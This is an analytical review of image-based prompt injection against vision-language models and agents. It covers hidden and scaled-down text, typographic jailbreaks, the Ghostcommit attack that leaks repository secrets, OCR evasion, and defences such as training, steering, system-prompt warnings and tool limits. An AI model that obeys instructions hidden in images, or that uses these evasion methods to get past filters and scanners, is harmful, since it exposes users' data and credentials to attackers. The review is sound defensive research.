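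- The combined method splits the prompt into three parts, hides each in its own copy of the image, and adds the copies together with weights such as 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. A change of 1 in the first copy shifts the sum by only 0.45, and the other copies shift it too, so the lowest bits of the result no longer spell anything.
- The neural method trains one network to hide the message and another to recover it. The training objective rewards invisibility, recovery by the second network, and escape from detectors. It contains no term for what the vision-language model answers.

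The results also don't match how hidden messages should behave. A message in the lowest bits should not survive even one round of compression, added noise and scaling, but after three rounds the lowest-bit method still succeeds in 11.2% of cases, against 18.9% before. Simple visible text succeeds in only 8.2% of cases, so the models supposedly obey invisible text three times as often as visible text. Pathade describes the combined method as an improvement, although it does worse than the neural method alone (24.3% against 31.8%). When people were tested on whether they noticed the changes, they picked out the altered image 54.2% of the time. Pathade calls this no different from chance, but the interval of 51.4% to 57.0% excludes 50%.

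Lenient scoring might account for some of the successes. Pathade measured success by similarity of meaning and by keywords, and the lowest of the three grades is a "subtle influence" on the answer. Harmless control prompts scored only 2.1%, which is somewhat reassuring, but a better control would score answers to the clean images against the attacker's prompts. Until someone else reproduces these rates, they are weak evidence of a gap between open-weight and commercial models, and even weaker evidence of what causes it.

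### Text that appears only when the image shrinks

Resizing can also create an instruction. In an image-scaling attack, the picture looks harmless at full size, and the instruction becomes legible only in the smaller version that the model receives.

The simplest resampling filter, nearest neighbour, keeps one pixel from each block and ignores the others. When an image shrinks from 3,000 to 1,000 pixels a side, only one pixel in nine is kept. An attacker can set those pixels to form text and leave the rest as an ordinary photograph. Bicubic filters calculate each new pixel from 16 old ones but weight some far more than others. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes an attack that brightens the heavily weighted pixels in dark parts of a picture. After shrinking, the dark background turns red and the letters remain black.

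Attacks that hide content in an image until it is shrunk are older than vision-language models, and earlier ones targeted image classifiers with a fixed input size. Trail of Bits, a security company, adapted the idea for prompt injection. Its attacks worked on the command-line tool, web interface and API for Google's Gemini, as well as on Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an agent from another company. In the main demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool a harmless-looking image. Shrinking the image revealed text that made the model send the user's calendar data to the attacker through Zapier, a service that connects applications. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size image, so even a careful user would have seen nothing wrong.

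Trail of Bits first had to find out which filter each service used. They sent test images of checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges, because each filter distorts these patterns differently. This usually revealed both the filter and the software library. Keeping the filter secret therefore makes the attack more work but doesn't prevent it.

Google's reply is available only second-hand. AllMind AI, a financial news site, reports Google as saying that the attack depends on a user switching off a safeguard and is not a flaw in the default configuration. Trail of Bits say they used the default configuration for Zapier's connection, which approves every tool call without asking. Both accounts can be true if Zapier's default overrides Google's. Google's reply covers the last step, the unapproved tool call, but not the difference between the picture the user sees and the one the model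 receives.

The report gives no success rates and tests no open-weight models, so it can't show whether open and commercial models differ in resistance. An open-weight model with a fixed input size, such as Gemma 3, should be an easier target, because every large image is shrunk and anyone can look up the resizing filter. Trail of Bits expect phones and other small devices to be more exposed for a similar reason. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a later talk on the same research at Black Hat Europe (2025), extends the idea to audio processing and to dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

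Trail of Bits recommends that services limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images, or at least show users what the model will receive. The newest defaults come close to the first suggestion, though the vendors say the reason is the need for fine detail and accurate coordinates. At original detail, GPT-5.6 rejects an image of 6,000 by 6,000 pixels, which would need 35,344 patches. But if a developer chooses high detail, OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* shows that the same image is shrunk to 2,500 patches, which makes the attack possible again. Anthropic gives developers the option to reject oversized images, and always rejects oversized screenshots from its computer-use and browser tools. The developer's own program then has to shrink the screenshots, so whether the attack works depends on the filter that program uses.

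A service that never shrinks images prevents scaling attacks, but it also passes an attacker's 8-pixel letters to the model at their original size.

### Blurring an image on purpose

Small text can vanish by accident, but a developer can also try to remove it deliberately. Chen and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on images already optimised against three commercial models in their tool-call scenario. One halves the resolution, then enlarges the image to its original size, which blurs the lettering. The other saves the image as a much lower-quality JPEG.

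| Processing | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Low-quality JPEG | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Resolution halved and restored | 4% | 25% | 57% |

Halving the image resolution almost stopped the attack on GPT-5.5, and reduced its success rate by about half on Claude and by a third on Gemini. Even at half resolution, the attack succeeded more often on Gemini than it did on the other two models without any defence. Small and faint lettering had also affected Gemini the least, so these results are consistent with Gemini being unusually good at reading unclear text.

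The difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude is harder to interpret. Restoring the image to its original size leaves the letters as large as before but less sharp. GPT-5.5 may depend more on sharp edges and Claude more on size, which would fit the earlier finding that Claude's rate kept rising as the letters got larger. We can't tell from the test whether either model failed to read the blurred line or read it and gave it less weight.

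Blurring also affects text that the user wants the model to read. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* warns that small details, such as email addresses and phone numbers on a form, tend to degrade first when an image shrinks. Chen and colleagues report only how often the attack succeeded after processing, so we don't know how much the processing harmed answers to users' questions. Pola's results for a stronger reduction, in *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, give some idea of the harm. At low detail, which limits images to 512 pixels a side, GPT-5.5 scored 65.2% on MMMU-Pro Vision, a set of exam questions shown as images, compared with 79.0% at the default setting. Low detail also cost more per question (5.1 cents against 4.5) because the model reasoned at greater length to compensate for the poorer image.

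Chen and colleagues did not adapt their attack to either form of processing, so an attacker who knows about the defence would probably succeed more often than the table shows. Such an attacker could use larger or bolder letters, or rerun the search with the processing in place. The search uses only the model's answers, which would already reflect the effect of the blur.

The same applies to any undisclosed image preprocessing by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The 47% and 85% rates for undefended models already reflect each vendor's preprocessing, because the attacker's queries went through it too. Undisclosed resizing can spoil an image optimised on another model, but it protects much less against readable text chosen by trial and error on the service itself.

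## Training: which instructions a model learns to obey

If a model can read an instruction in an image, its training largely determines whether it obeys. Developers train models in several ways, some of which make a model more likely to obey and others less.

Visual instruction tuning, used early on to train LLaVA, uses examples made of an image, a request and a good answer. It rewards the model for doing what the request asks, even when that means acting on text in the image. The method doesn't teach the model that some of that text may come from a stranger, so good instruction tuning can by itself make injections more effective.

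Refusal training uses harmful requests paired with refusals, or pairs of answers with the safer one marked. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar, 2026) lists several such datasets for images, including VLGuard and SPA-VL. The model learns to judge a request by its content. This helps against jailbreaks, but an injected instruction to recommend a shop isn't harmful in itself, so the model has no reason to refuse it.

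Training can also teach a model to rank instructions by their source. Wallace and colleagues proposed the usual order in 2024, with the system message first, then the user, then the output of tools. The developer builds conversations in which these sources conflict and rewards the model for following the higher-ranked one. Some of this ranking may arise without being planned. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a paper on the software that connects models to tools, points out that models in ordinary training conversations almost always obey the system prompt. A model that merely learns the patterns in such data will give more weight to system text than to tool text.

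Finally, developers can train on simulated attacks, rewarding the model for doing the user's task and ignoring the injected one.

### Where an image ranks

The first edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) gives every message a role, such as developer, user or tool, and allows its content to be text or an image. A photograph that a user uploads therefore arrives in a user message, but text in the photograph does not get the user's authority. The relevant rule, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, treats images, quoted text, attached files and tool output as untrusted by default. The April 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) also assigns each instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. A model should therefore follow the user's typed request over a stranger's text in the user's photograph, even though both arrive in one message.

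Sansoterra and colleagues use a different ranking, in which the system prompt tells the model to treat instructions in images as part of the user's input. This works when the user is the attacker and is using the image to try to get around the system prompt. In an injection, however, it gives the attacker's text the same rank as the user's question, so even a model that had learned the ranking perfectly would have no rule for preferring the question.

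Outsiders know much more about the rules than about the training that teaches them. The *Model Spec* doesn't record the training examples, and open weights don't reveal them either. The European Open Source AI Index's page *Mistral Large 3* finds no information on the data used for that model's pretraining or fine-tuning, although anyone can download the weights. Alibaba's technical report describes the stages of Qwen3-VL's training, which is more than most users of a commercial model get. Some of the data used to teach models which instructions take priority is also public. Sansoterra and colleagues cite IH-Challenge, a set of conflicting text instructions that improved GPT-5-mini's results in adversarial tests. For most models, though, researchers have to infer the training from the model's behaviour.

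### A thousand harmful prompts, typed and pictured

Balakrishnan and colleagues at Cisco compared how well models refuse harmful requests in text and in images. They took 1,000 prompts from SALAD-Bench, a public collection of harmful requests written with known jailbreak techniques, choosing only prompts that fit on a 1,024-pixel square in 28-pixel type. Four models received each prompt as typed text and as black lettering on a white image, at twelve sizes. The judge counted an attack as successful if the response contained any information that could help someone with the harmful aim, even if the model added warnings, so the success rates are higher than a stricter judge would give.

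The table shows how often each model complied.

| Form of the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |
| Image, 6-pixel type | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Image, 8-pixel type | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| Image, 10-pixel type | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| Image, 20-pixel type | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
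| Image, 28-pixel type | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| Highest rate at any size | 7.7% | 21.6% | 75.5% | 48.2% |

Very small type protected all four models to some extent, but their compliance rates leveled off once the type reached about 10 pixels. Above that size, GPT-4o's rate stayed between 5.7% and 7.7% while the letters almost tripled in height, so poor reading can hardly be what limited it. GPT-4o complied with the same prompts 35.6% of the time when they were typed, so it must respond differently to a legible request in an image than to a typed one. The same must be true of Claude. For Qwen3-VL-4B, it made almost no difference whether the request was typed or shown in an image.

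Cisco ran Qwen3-VL-4B locally and accessed the other three models through Microsoft's Azure service with its filters turned off, so the differences probably come from the models rather than from those filters.

In a blog post about the study, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues suggest that Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-VL-4B have weaker safety training for images. But Qwen3-VL-4B's training may not be weaker, since it refused typed requests about as often as Claude did and refused almost as often when the requests were in images. GPT-4o and Claude became more cautious when the request was in an image, which needs explaining because earlier research found the opposite. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark in which moving harmful requests into images raised compliance from 5% to 77%, even where the underlying language model had learned to refuse.

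Developers may have added refusal training for images since then, or may have taught their models to give writing in images less authority. Part of the difference may also come from the prompts. About a quarter of them used GCG, which appends a string of odd-looking characters chosen by an optimiser for their effect on text models. These prompts worked on GPT-4o in 76.4% of cases when typed, but in only 4.9% as 20-pixel images. Weighted by the number of prompts, GCG accounts for nearly 60% of GPT-4o's total drop and about 40% of Claude's. A string tuned to text tokens may have no effect as visual tokens, in which case the model refuses the bare request as it normally would, even without special training for images.

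This can't be the whole explanation. On the 582 jailbreaks written in ordinary language, Claude's rate still fell by about half, from 42.8% to 21.0%. Those prompts contain no optimised string that could stop working in an image, so Claude is probably more cautious with requests that appear in images.

### Blur, rotation and a mislabelled model

Cisco also altered the 20-pixel images. The table gives the compliance rates for the changes that mattered most, along with moderate blur for comparison.

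| Alteration | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| Heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| Blur, noise and low contrast | 3.0% | 3.2% | 44.6% | 28.7% |
| Rotation by 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| Rotation by 90° | 4.8% | 9.2% | 39.9% | 18.2% |

Turning the text by 30° cut Claude's rate by 54%, proportionally more than it cut the rate for Mistral Large 3 or Qwen3-VL-4B. The Cisco blog post correctly says that the rate roughly halved for all three. The paper describes GPT-4o and Claude as relatively stable under rotation, which is true of GPT-4o but not of Claude. Noise, inverted colours, a grey background and low contrast had little effect.

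The unaltered images should have given the same rates as the 20-pixel row in the previous table, but Qwen3-VL-4B scored 43.4% on them and 48.2% in that row. Balakrishnan and colleagues don't explain the difference, and until someone does, changes of less than about five points in these tables are not worth interpreting.

Cisco found that attack success correlates with the embedding distance between an image and the typed version of its text. Heavy blur increased this distance by 12%. The distance is the same whichever model receives the image, so it can help predict which images will work but can't explain why Mistral Large 3 complied with ten times as many as GPT-4o did.

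The paper counts Mistral Large 3 among its three proprietary models. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announces that both the base version and the instruction-tuned version are available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to download, change and redistribute them. Microsoft likewise tells its Azure customers that they can export the weights. The label probably reflects how Cisco reached the model, since it used the hosted service. Moving it to the open-weight group changes the susceptibility gap considerably:

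| Form of the prompt | Gap as the paper groups the models | Gap with Mistral Large 3 as open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | −7 points | +26 points |
| Highest image rate | +13 points | +47 points |

For images, the regrouped means are 61.9% for the open-weight models and 14.7% for the commercial ones. The gap is similar, at 49 points, when all four models are compared at 20 pixels, so it does not come from using each model's highest rate. Heavy blur or rotation narrows it to 22–24 points, mainly because the open-weight rates started higher and could fall further.

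Four models in two pairs can't support a general claim. There are only six ways to assign the models to the two pairs, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. Size also complicates the comparison. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for any one token, while Qwen3-VL-4B has 4 billion, and we don't know how large GPT-4o and Claude are. Mistral complied far more often than Qwen, so small size alone doesn't explain the result.

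The prompts were also jailbreaks without a benign task, so the rates say little about whether these models would obey a stranger's harmless-looking instruction.

### Changing only the training

Comparing finished products can't separate the effect of training from the effects of size, age or architecture. Sansoterra and colleagues avoided this problem by training the same models in several ways. They used the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL that write out their reasoning before answering.

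Their 7,192 training examples contain nothing harmful. Each has a system instruction, such as to answer in exactly three paragraphs, and a user request that either fits it or conflicts with it. A small program checks each answer and rewards the model for doing the user's task when the two are compatible and for following the system instruction when they conflict. One version of the dataset presents the user's requests as text, another presents the same requests as images, and a third mixes the two.

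They then tried jailbreaks. FigStep displays a harmful request in an image. MML-WR, a harder test, splits the request between image and text, so the model has to combine the two to understand it. Every trained model also had a system prompt with safety rules, and the second row of the table shows the effect of that prompt alone.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-4B | FigStep | MML-WR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0% | 29.0% |
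| With the safety prompt | 13.8% | 27.0% |
| Prompt and text training | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| Prompt and image training | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Prompt and mixed training | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| Prompt and image training without conflicts | 0.0% | 22.6% |

Training on text alone produced about three quarters as much improvement on MML-WR as mixed training. A ranking learned from text therefore largely applies to images too. A commercial vendor that has trained its model on conflicts between typed instructions would probably gain some protection against instructions in images without aiming for it.

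The last row is a control in which the requests in the images always agreed with the system prompt, so the model practised reading instructions in images but never had to choose between sources. Its result on MML-WR was 22.6%, compared with 7.4% for image training with conflicts. Practice reading instructions in images was therefore enough for FigStep but not for MML-WR, the harder attack.

Training also had a larger effect than the difference in size. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 13.2% on MML-WR, while the trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 5.4%. So training can produce this kind of gap between two models with identical architecture.

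Mixed training did not help everywhere. When the hidden text was also mirrored, the larger model did worse after mixed training than with the safety prompt alone (15.3% against 10.6%, counting only the cases where it decoded the text). In a test of web agents, mixed training reduced compliance with harmful tasks from 26.0% to 18.0%, a much smaller effect than on single images. On a text benchmark of jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes, the 8-billion-parameter model's success with the harmless requests fell from 96.0% to 87.2% after mixed training, and to 77.6% after text training. The automated judge agreed with people on only 80% of a sample.

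This training ranks images as user input, so its success against jailbreaks is weak evidence of how a model will handle injections. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tests a conflict closer to the one in an injection. The model sees an image of a printed task, such as classifying a restaurant review, while the user asks it to transcribe the text. Qwen3-VL-8B answered the review example with only "Negative". It had read the image well enough to do the printed task, but did that task instead of the user's. After reinforcement learning on 13,547 examples, it transcribed the whole text.

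Leaving the conflicting images out of the training made little difference. Training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the whole benchmark from 78.7% to 88.4% without those images and to 89.3% with them. The overall score includes many ordinary tasks, so it could hide a somewhat larger effect on the conflicting images. Even so, training a model to satisfy every detail of a typed request may already make it less likely to do something else. Open-weight models without this training also differed. Adding the conflicting images to the test lowered MiMo-VL-7B's score by 6.7 points and raised MiniCPM-V 4.5's by 3.4. Xiao and colleagues tested no commercial model, and transcription is only one kind of user request.

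### Training on simulated injections

SecAlign is a published method for training a model to resist instructions injected into text. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that the method made large models much worse at legitimate agent tasks, and revised it.

Both versions put untrusted data in a separate message with its own role and insert a stray instruction into it. In one example, the user wants a recipe for a dish, and the data contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The good answer is a recipe and the bad answer is about yoga. Training then minimises

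loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(good) / π₀(good)) − log(π(bad) / π₀(bad))])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training reacts. The two models start out identical, so the bracket is initially zero and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

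The original method nearly always placed the stray instruction at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in an agent is often the user's own request. The revised method puts about half of the injections at the beginning. On AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, this raised the share of legitimate tasks completed by Llama 3.3 70B from 15.5% to 84.5%. The revised method also has the original model generate both answers, so that training does not push it towards another model's style.

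After this training, the success rate of injections fell from 99.7% to 4.0% on SEP, a benchmark of stray instructions in data, and from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo. Across eight tests of ordinary ability, the largest drop was 2.7 points. An open-weight model can therefore learn to resist typed injections with little loss of ordinary ability, at least when the attacks are fixed. The team also reports better resistance than SecAlign against attacks optimised on the model, but calls its work an initial step, not a solution.

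It is uncertain how much of this carries over to images. Llama 3.3 70B doesn't accept image input, and the defence depends on the application putting untrusted content in the right role. An image uploaded by a user normally goes in the user's message. According to *When Context Gets Root*, models learn to give more influence to content with a privileged label, so a stranger's text in such an image could gain influence from the label on the user's message.

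In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign-style training to images. They placed an injected instruction, in black text on a white background, beside each picture and asked Qwen2-VL-7B a question about the picture. Without a defence, the model correctly carried out the injected instruction in 25.1% of cases. After the training, it did so in 2.3%, but its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 49.6% to 40.7%.

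### Steering the model from inside

ARGUS itself leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal activity as it writes. Lu and colleagues first recorded that activity in two situations, with the model partway through an answer to the user or partway through an answer to the attacker. In each layer they then trained a probe to tell the two apart. The probe defines a direction v in the space of activations, pointing from serving the user to serving the attacker, and the defence moves the activity the other way:

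new activation = old activation − α × v

The number α sets the steering strength. Steering worked best in the middle layers, and a large enough α stopped the injections completely, but it also damaged the answers. ARGUS therefore searches for a direction that does less damage, and after the first token it steers only as strongly as needed. It steers only when another probe detects an injection. A final probe checks the result, and if the steering seems to have failed, ARGUS replaces the answer with a refusal.

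The probes were close to 100% accurate in most layers, but the two kinds of answer also differed in content, and the probes could have detected that difference instead. The steering results are better evidence. Steering one way along the direction made the model follow the user more often, and steering the other way made it follow the attacker more often, so the direction does affect which instruction the model follows.

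On the same test, ARGUS cut the attacker's success rate to 0.1%, left accuracy on clean images at 49.6%, and added about 3 milliseconds per image. The test injections were worded differently from those used to build ARGUS, but they all told the model to ignore its other instructions and print a string of characters, and nobody revised them in response to the defence.

Lu and colleagues also assume that the attacker has no access to the weights, which is the assumption most likely to fail for an open-weight model. Anyone can download Qwen2-VL-7B, train similar probes on it, and try to optimise an image so that the probes classify the model's internal activity as safe. Whether that would work is an open question.

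These defences don't yet show that open-weight models can catch up with the most resistant commercial ones. Neither team tested a commercial model in the experiments described here, so their results don't measure the gap. Near-zero success rates for fixed attacks also poorly predict how well a model will resist a determined attacker, as the adaptive search in *Repeat-After-Me* showed.

Operators of open-weight models can use these defences, unlike customers of commercial models, because steering and retraining both require access to the weights. But the operators have to install them. Comparisons between open and commercial models normally use open-weight models as downloaded, without these defences, so the gap stays the same however good the defences are.

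### Evidence that would isolate training

The *Meta-SecAlign* team has also applied its method to Qwen3.6-27B, which accepts images and made the attacker's tool call in 96% of cases in *Repeat-After-Me*. Researchers could already run the same adaptive attack on that model before and after the training, with the same query limit, which would keep size, age, architecture and preprocessing fixed. They would need to test the image both in the user's message and in the role for untrusted data to find out whether the protection depends on the label. Asking both versions to transcribe the injected line and to make legitimate tool calls would show whether the training had merely damaged the model's reading or its use of tools.

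Researchers could give further versions of the same model only refusal training, only training on ranked sources, or only simulated injections. By the reasoning above, refusal training should help against Cisco's prompts but do little against a harmless-looking tool call. If it helped equally against both, the distinction between judging content and judging its source would matter less than it seems to.

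If the trained Qwen3.6-27B fell from 96% to about 47%, the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, that would show that training alone can produce a gap as large as the one between these models. Anthropic and OpenAI may still have reached their rate by other means, including filters that outsiders can't see. Only the vendors have copies of their models from before and after each training stage. They could show how much each stage contributed by running the same attack on those copies with the filters off and publishing the rates.

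## Safeguards around the model: filters, warnings and limits on tools

Two services can run the same model weights and still differ in how often an injection does harm, because other software acts before and after the model. This matters most for agents. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the program that turns the model's output into commands, file reads and network requests. The harness also contains the approval rules, tool permissions and limits on which files the agent can reach.

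For an attack that needs a tool call, the chance of harm is a product of three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(instruction passes the filters) × P(model makes the call, having received it) × P(software lets the call through)

A test of the model without its safeguards measures only the middle factor. In Chen and colleagues' adaptive tool-call test, attacks succeeded an average of 94% of the time against the open-weight models and 60% against the commercial ones. If the same harness had blocked 95% of the attacker's calls for every model, those averages would have fallen to 4.7% and 3.0%, and the gap from 34 percentage points to less than 2. About one and a half times as many attacks would still have succeeded against the open-weight models.

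### Finding the text

A filter for text in images usually starts with optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of letters into typed text that another program can inspect. The OCR has to read text at least as well as the model it protects. OCR that needs clear print would miss the faint lines that Gemini 3.1 Pro followed.

DeepKeep (2026), a company that sells AI security software, claims to have exploited this kind of difference with an attack called InkJect. It says slanted or distorted lettering got past OCR scanners while the models could still read it. Its July press release lists the commercial models GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible. The attacker leaves an image in a public code repository, and the model opens it when a developer asks for a feature based on that repository. In one test, the developer wanted a simple information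 page, and the model also built a login system with administrator credentials that the attacker could use.

The claim about scanners is plausible, but the release gives no success rates and doesn't name the scanners. DeepKeep also says that academics have published little more than one paper on this type of attack, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly twenty works on image attacks that Chen and colleagues cite. DeepKeep names no open-weight models, so InkJect can't show whether commercial models are more or less susceptible than open ones.

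A scanner also has to open an image to find instructions hidden in it. Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga, of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City, built an attack called Ghostcommit that exploits tools that skip images. They disclosed it on 11 July 2026, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. The attacker proposes a change to a software project that adds a PNG image containing instructions and a text file directing coding agents to the image. Two automatic reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, read code and documentation but skip images by default, and people seldom open them either. Chattopadhyay and Ediga also examined 6,480 proposed changes to 300 active public projects. Of the changes that the projects accepted, 73% had received no substantive review from a person or a bot.

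The attack takes effect later, when a developer asks a coding agent to do routine work. The agent reads the text file, opens the image, and copies the project's passwords and keys into the new code as a list of numbers. Scanners that search code for leaked passwords don't recognise them in that form.

### Deciding whether the text is an injection

Once a scanner has extracted the text, a classifier has to determine whether it contains an injection. This is difficult because documents are full of legitimate instructions, such as where to sign a form. Injections are also rare, so most of the alarms from even an accurate classifier are false. Suppose one image in 10,000 contains an injection, and the classifier catches 99% of injections while wrongly flagging 1% of clean images. In 10,000 images, it would flag about 100 clean ones and, almost certainly, the one attack. Blocking every flagged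 image would turn away about 100 honest users for each attacker, which is a reason to make the classifier less strict or to use its result only as a warning.

Chen and colleagues tested three defences based on extracted text and two based on the system prompt, using the tool-call images they had already optimised against the undefended commercial models.

| Protection | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
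|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Prompt: text in images is data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Prompt: no tool unless the user asks | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Extracted text with injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, plus a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| All extracted text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

For the filtered version, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted the text and left out anything it judged to be an injection. But the target model received the filtered text together with the original image, so it could still read the injected line. The filtered text can only have helped indirectly, perhaps by making the answer to the user's question easier to find. It cut Gemini's rate by almost half and GPT-5.5's by 9 points, which could be chance.

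An operator could instead withhold the image and pass on only the filtered text. The model would then receive the injected line only if the filter missed it, but it would lose photographs, charts and the page layout. Chen and colleagues did not test this.

The most effective defence tested gave the model all the extracted text, including the attacker's line, between two notices saying that the text was untrusted and that the model should not follow instructions in it. The average rate fell from 60% to 11%. This may have worked because the attacker's line now appeared both in the image and in the text labelled as untrusted, so the model could match the two. Filtering had removed the line from the extracted text, leaving the model no labelled copy to compare with the image.

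Anyone can copy this defence, since it takes two fixed notices and one extra call to a model that reads text. Several open-weight models now read text about as well as commercial ones, so an operator could run the scanner on the same machine as the main model.

### Warning the model in its system prompt

A warning is even easier to add, and on some models it works nearly as well. Chen and colleagues tested two prompts. One told the model to treat text in images as material to summarise and never as commands. The other told it to use a tool only when the user's current message explicitly requested one, and to ignore injected instructions. Either prompt cut Gemini's rate from 85% to below 20% and Claude's from 47% to about 10%. The tool-use warning changed GPT-5.5's rate by only one percentage point.

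Without a warning, Gemini was 38 points more susceptible than GPT-5.5, but it was 22 points less susceptible when the prompt told both models to treat text in images as data. A comparison with no such warning in the system prompt therefore measures default behaviour, which can be a poor guide to how a model behaves in an application whose developer has written a sensible prompt.

It is unclear why the warning had little effect on GPT-5.5. Under OpenAI's published rules, text in images already has no authority, so training may have taught GPT-5.5 most of what the warning contains. If so, the injections that succeeded would be those that get around such a rule, for instance by posing as part of the user's message. Or GPT-5.5 may give this kind of system instruction little weight when there is a precise target to copy. The other defences helped it more, as did halving the image's resolution.

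For GPT-5.5, at least, luck can't explain much of the fall in the optimised images' success rate under the other defences. If many of the images had worked only once, by luck, any defence would have looked good, including the tool-use warning. But the images still succeeded 46 times out of 100 with that warning in place, against 47 without it.

The tests still favour the defender. The tool-use warning quotes the opening phrase of Chen and colleagues' standard injection as an example of what to ignore, and the attacker had no chance to revise the images against the defences. The warning that protected GPT-4V in the 2024 test was also tested only against a fixed attack. In the OpenClaw simulation, whose prompts already contain such warnings, an adaptive attacker who sent both a message and an image succeeded in 90% of cases against GPT-5.5 and 100% against Gemini.

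Chen and colleagues tried none of these defences on their three open-weight models. Among the commercial models, the defensive prompts helped Gemini, the most susceptible, the most, so they might also help the open-weight models a lot. But a warning works only if training has taught the model to give the system prompt priority over the image, and open-weight models may differ widely in how well they learned this.

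### Restricting tools

Unlike filters and warnings, a limit on tools doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. The users' questions in Chen and colleagues' test never required a tool, and if the application had offered none, none of the six models could have made the attacker's call.

Most agents need tools to be useful, so in practice developers restrict what those tools can do. In a developer blog on GPT-6 Astra, Tenten recommends read-only access by default, with separate permission for writing, deleting, deploying and sending messages, and passwords that expire quickly. How the application displays answers needs similar limits. In Rehberger's 2023 demonstration, private text left the chat through the web address of an image, without any tool call.

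Such limits can fail where they interact. Help Net Security reports that Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, attacked the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own repositories and default configurations. His instructions arrived as text, but the same limits apply after an injection through an image. He extracted secrets from Anthropic's pipeline several times, finding a new route after each patch. One check approved a command because it looked safe, and a later stage published the command's output by default. Google's Gemini CLI did not enforce a restriction set by the operator, and the resulting security advisory has the highest possible severity score, 10.0. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, one stage of a workflow could write files that the next stage treated as trusted context.

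A commercial vendor's harness can have serious security flaws, so an operator who writes a simpler one for an open-weight model isn't necessarily less protected. Meged tested only commercial agents, so his findings don't allow a comparison between the two.

### One model in three coding tools

Ghostcommit is a more direct test of the harness, because Chattopadhyay and Ediga ran the same model in different coding tools. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet read the image and wrote the secrets into the code in both Cursor and Google's Antigravity. In Anthropic's Claude Code, it read the same instructions and refused, explaining that leaking secrets was inappropriate. Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tried, while the other two tools leaked secrets with several.

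Sonnet refused to attempt the forbidden action, so Claude Code did not have to block it. Something in the way Claude Code instructs the model or presents the files must have led to the refusal. In the formula above, this harness lowered the middle factor, which people usually treat as a property of the weights.

Neither Malwarebytes nor NSFOCUS gives the number of runs, so the differences may be less absolute than they sound. The image was also accompanied by a text file that the agent treated as the project's own conventions, which gave the instruction more authority than it would have in a stranger's photograph. Claude Code's refusals don't make it safe in general, as Meged's attacks on Anthropic's pipeline show. Even with these caveats, comparing Sonnet in Cursor with an open-weight model in Claude Code would reveal very little about the two models.

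### Asking the user to confirm

The last protection is to show the user what the agent is about to do and wait for approval. CyberMaterial (2025) recommends explicit confirmation for every sensitive tool call, in response to the image-scaling attack that sent out calendar data through Zapier. Confirmation can stop an attack that has got past every earlier protection, since the user knows whether they asked the agent to send a message.

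User approval works only if the request shows the true action. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* reports that Wiz Research found coding assistants whose approval window named a harmless file while the edit went to a sensitive one. Some attacks also involve nothing unusual to approve. In DeepKeep's example, the developer had asked for changes to a website, and the attacker's login system was another change to the same website, so only someone who read the code would have found it.

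### Which protections come with the model

The safeguards around a model depend less on whether its weights are public than on whether someone has built it into a product. An API, the interface through which other programs call a model, comes with far fewer safeguards than a finished application.

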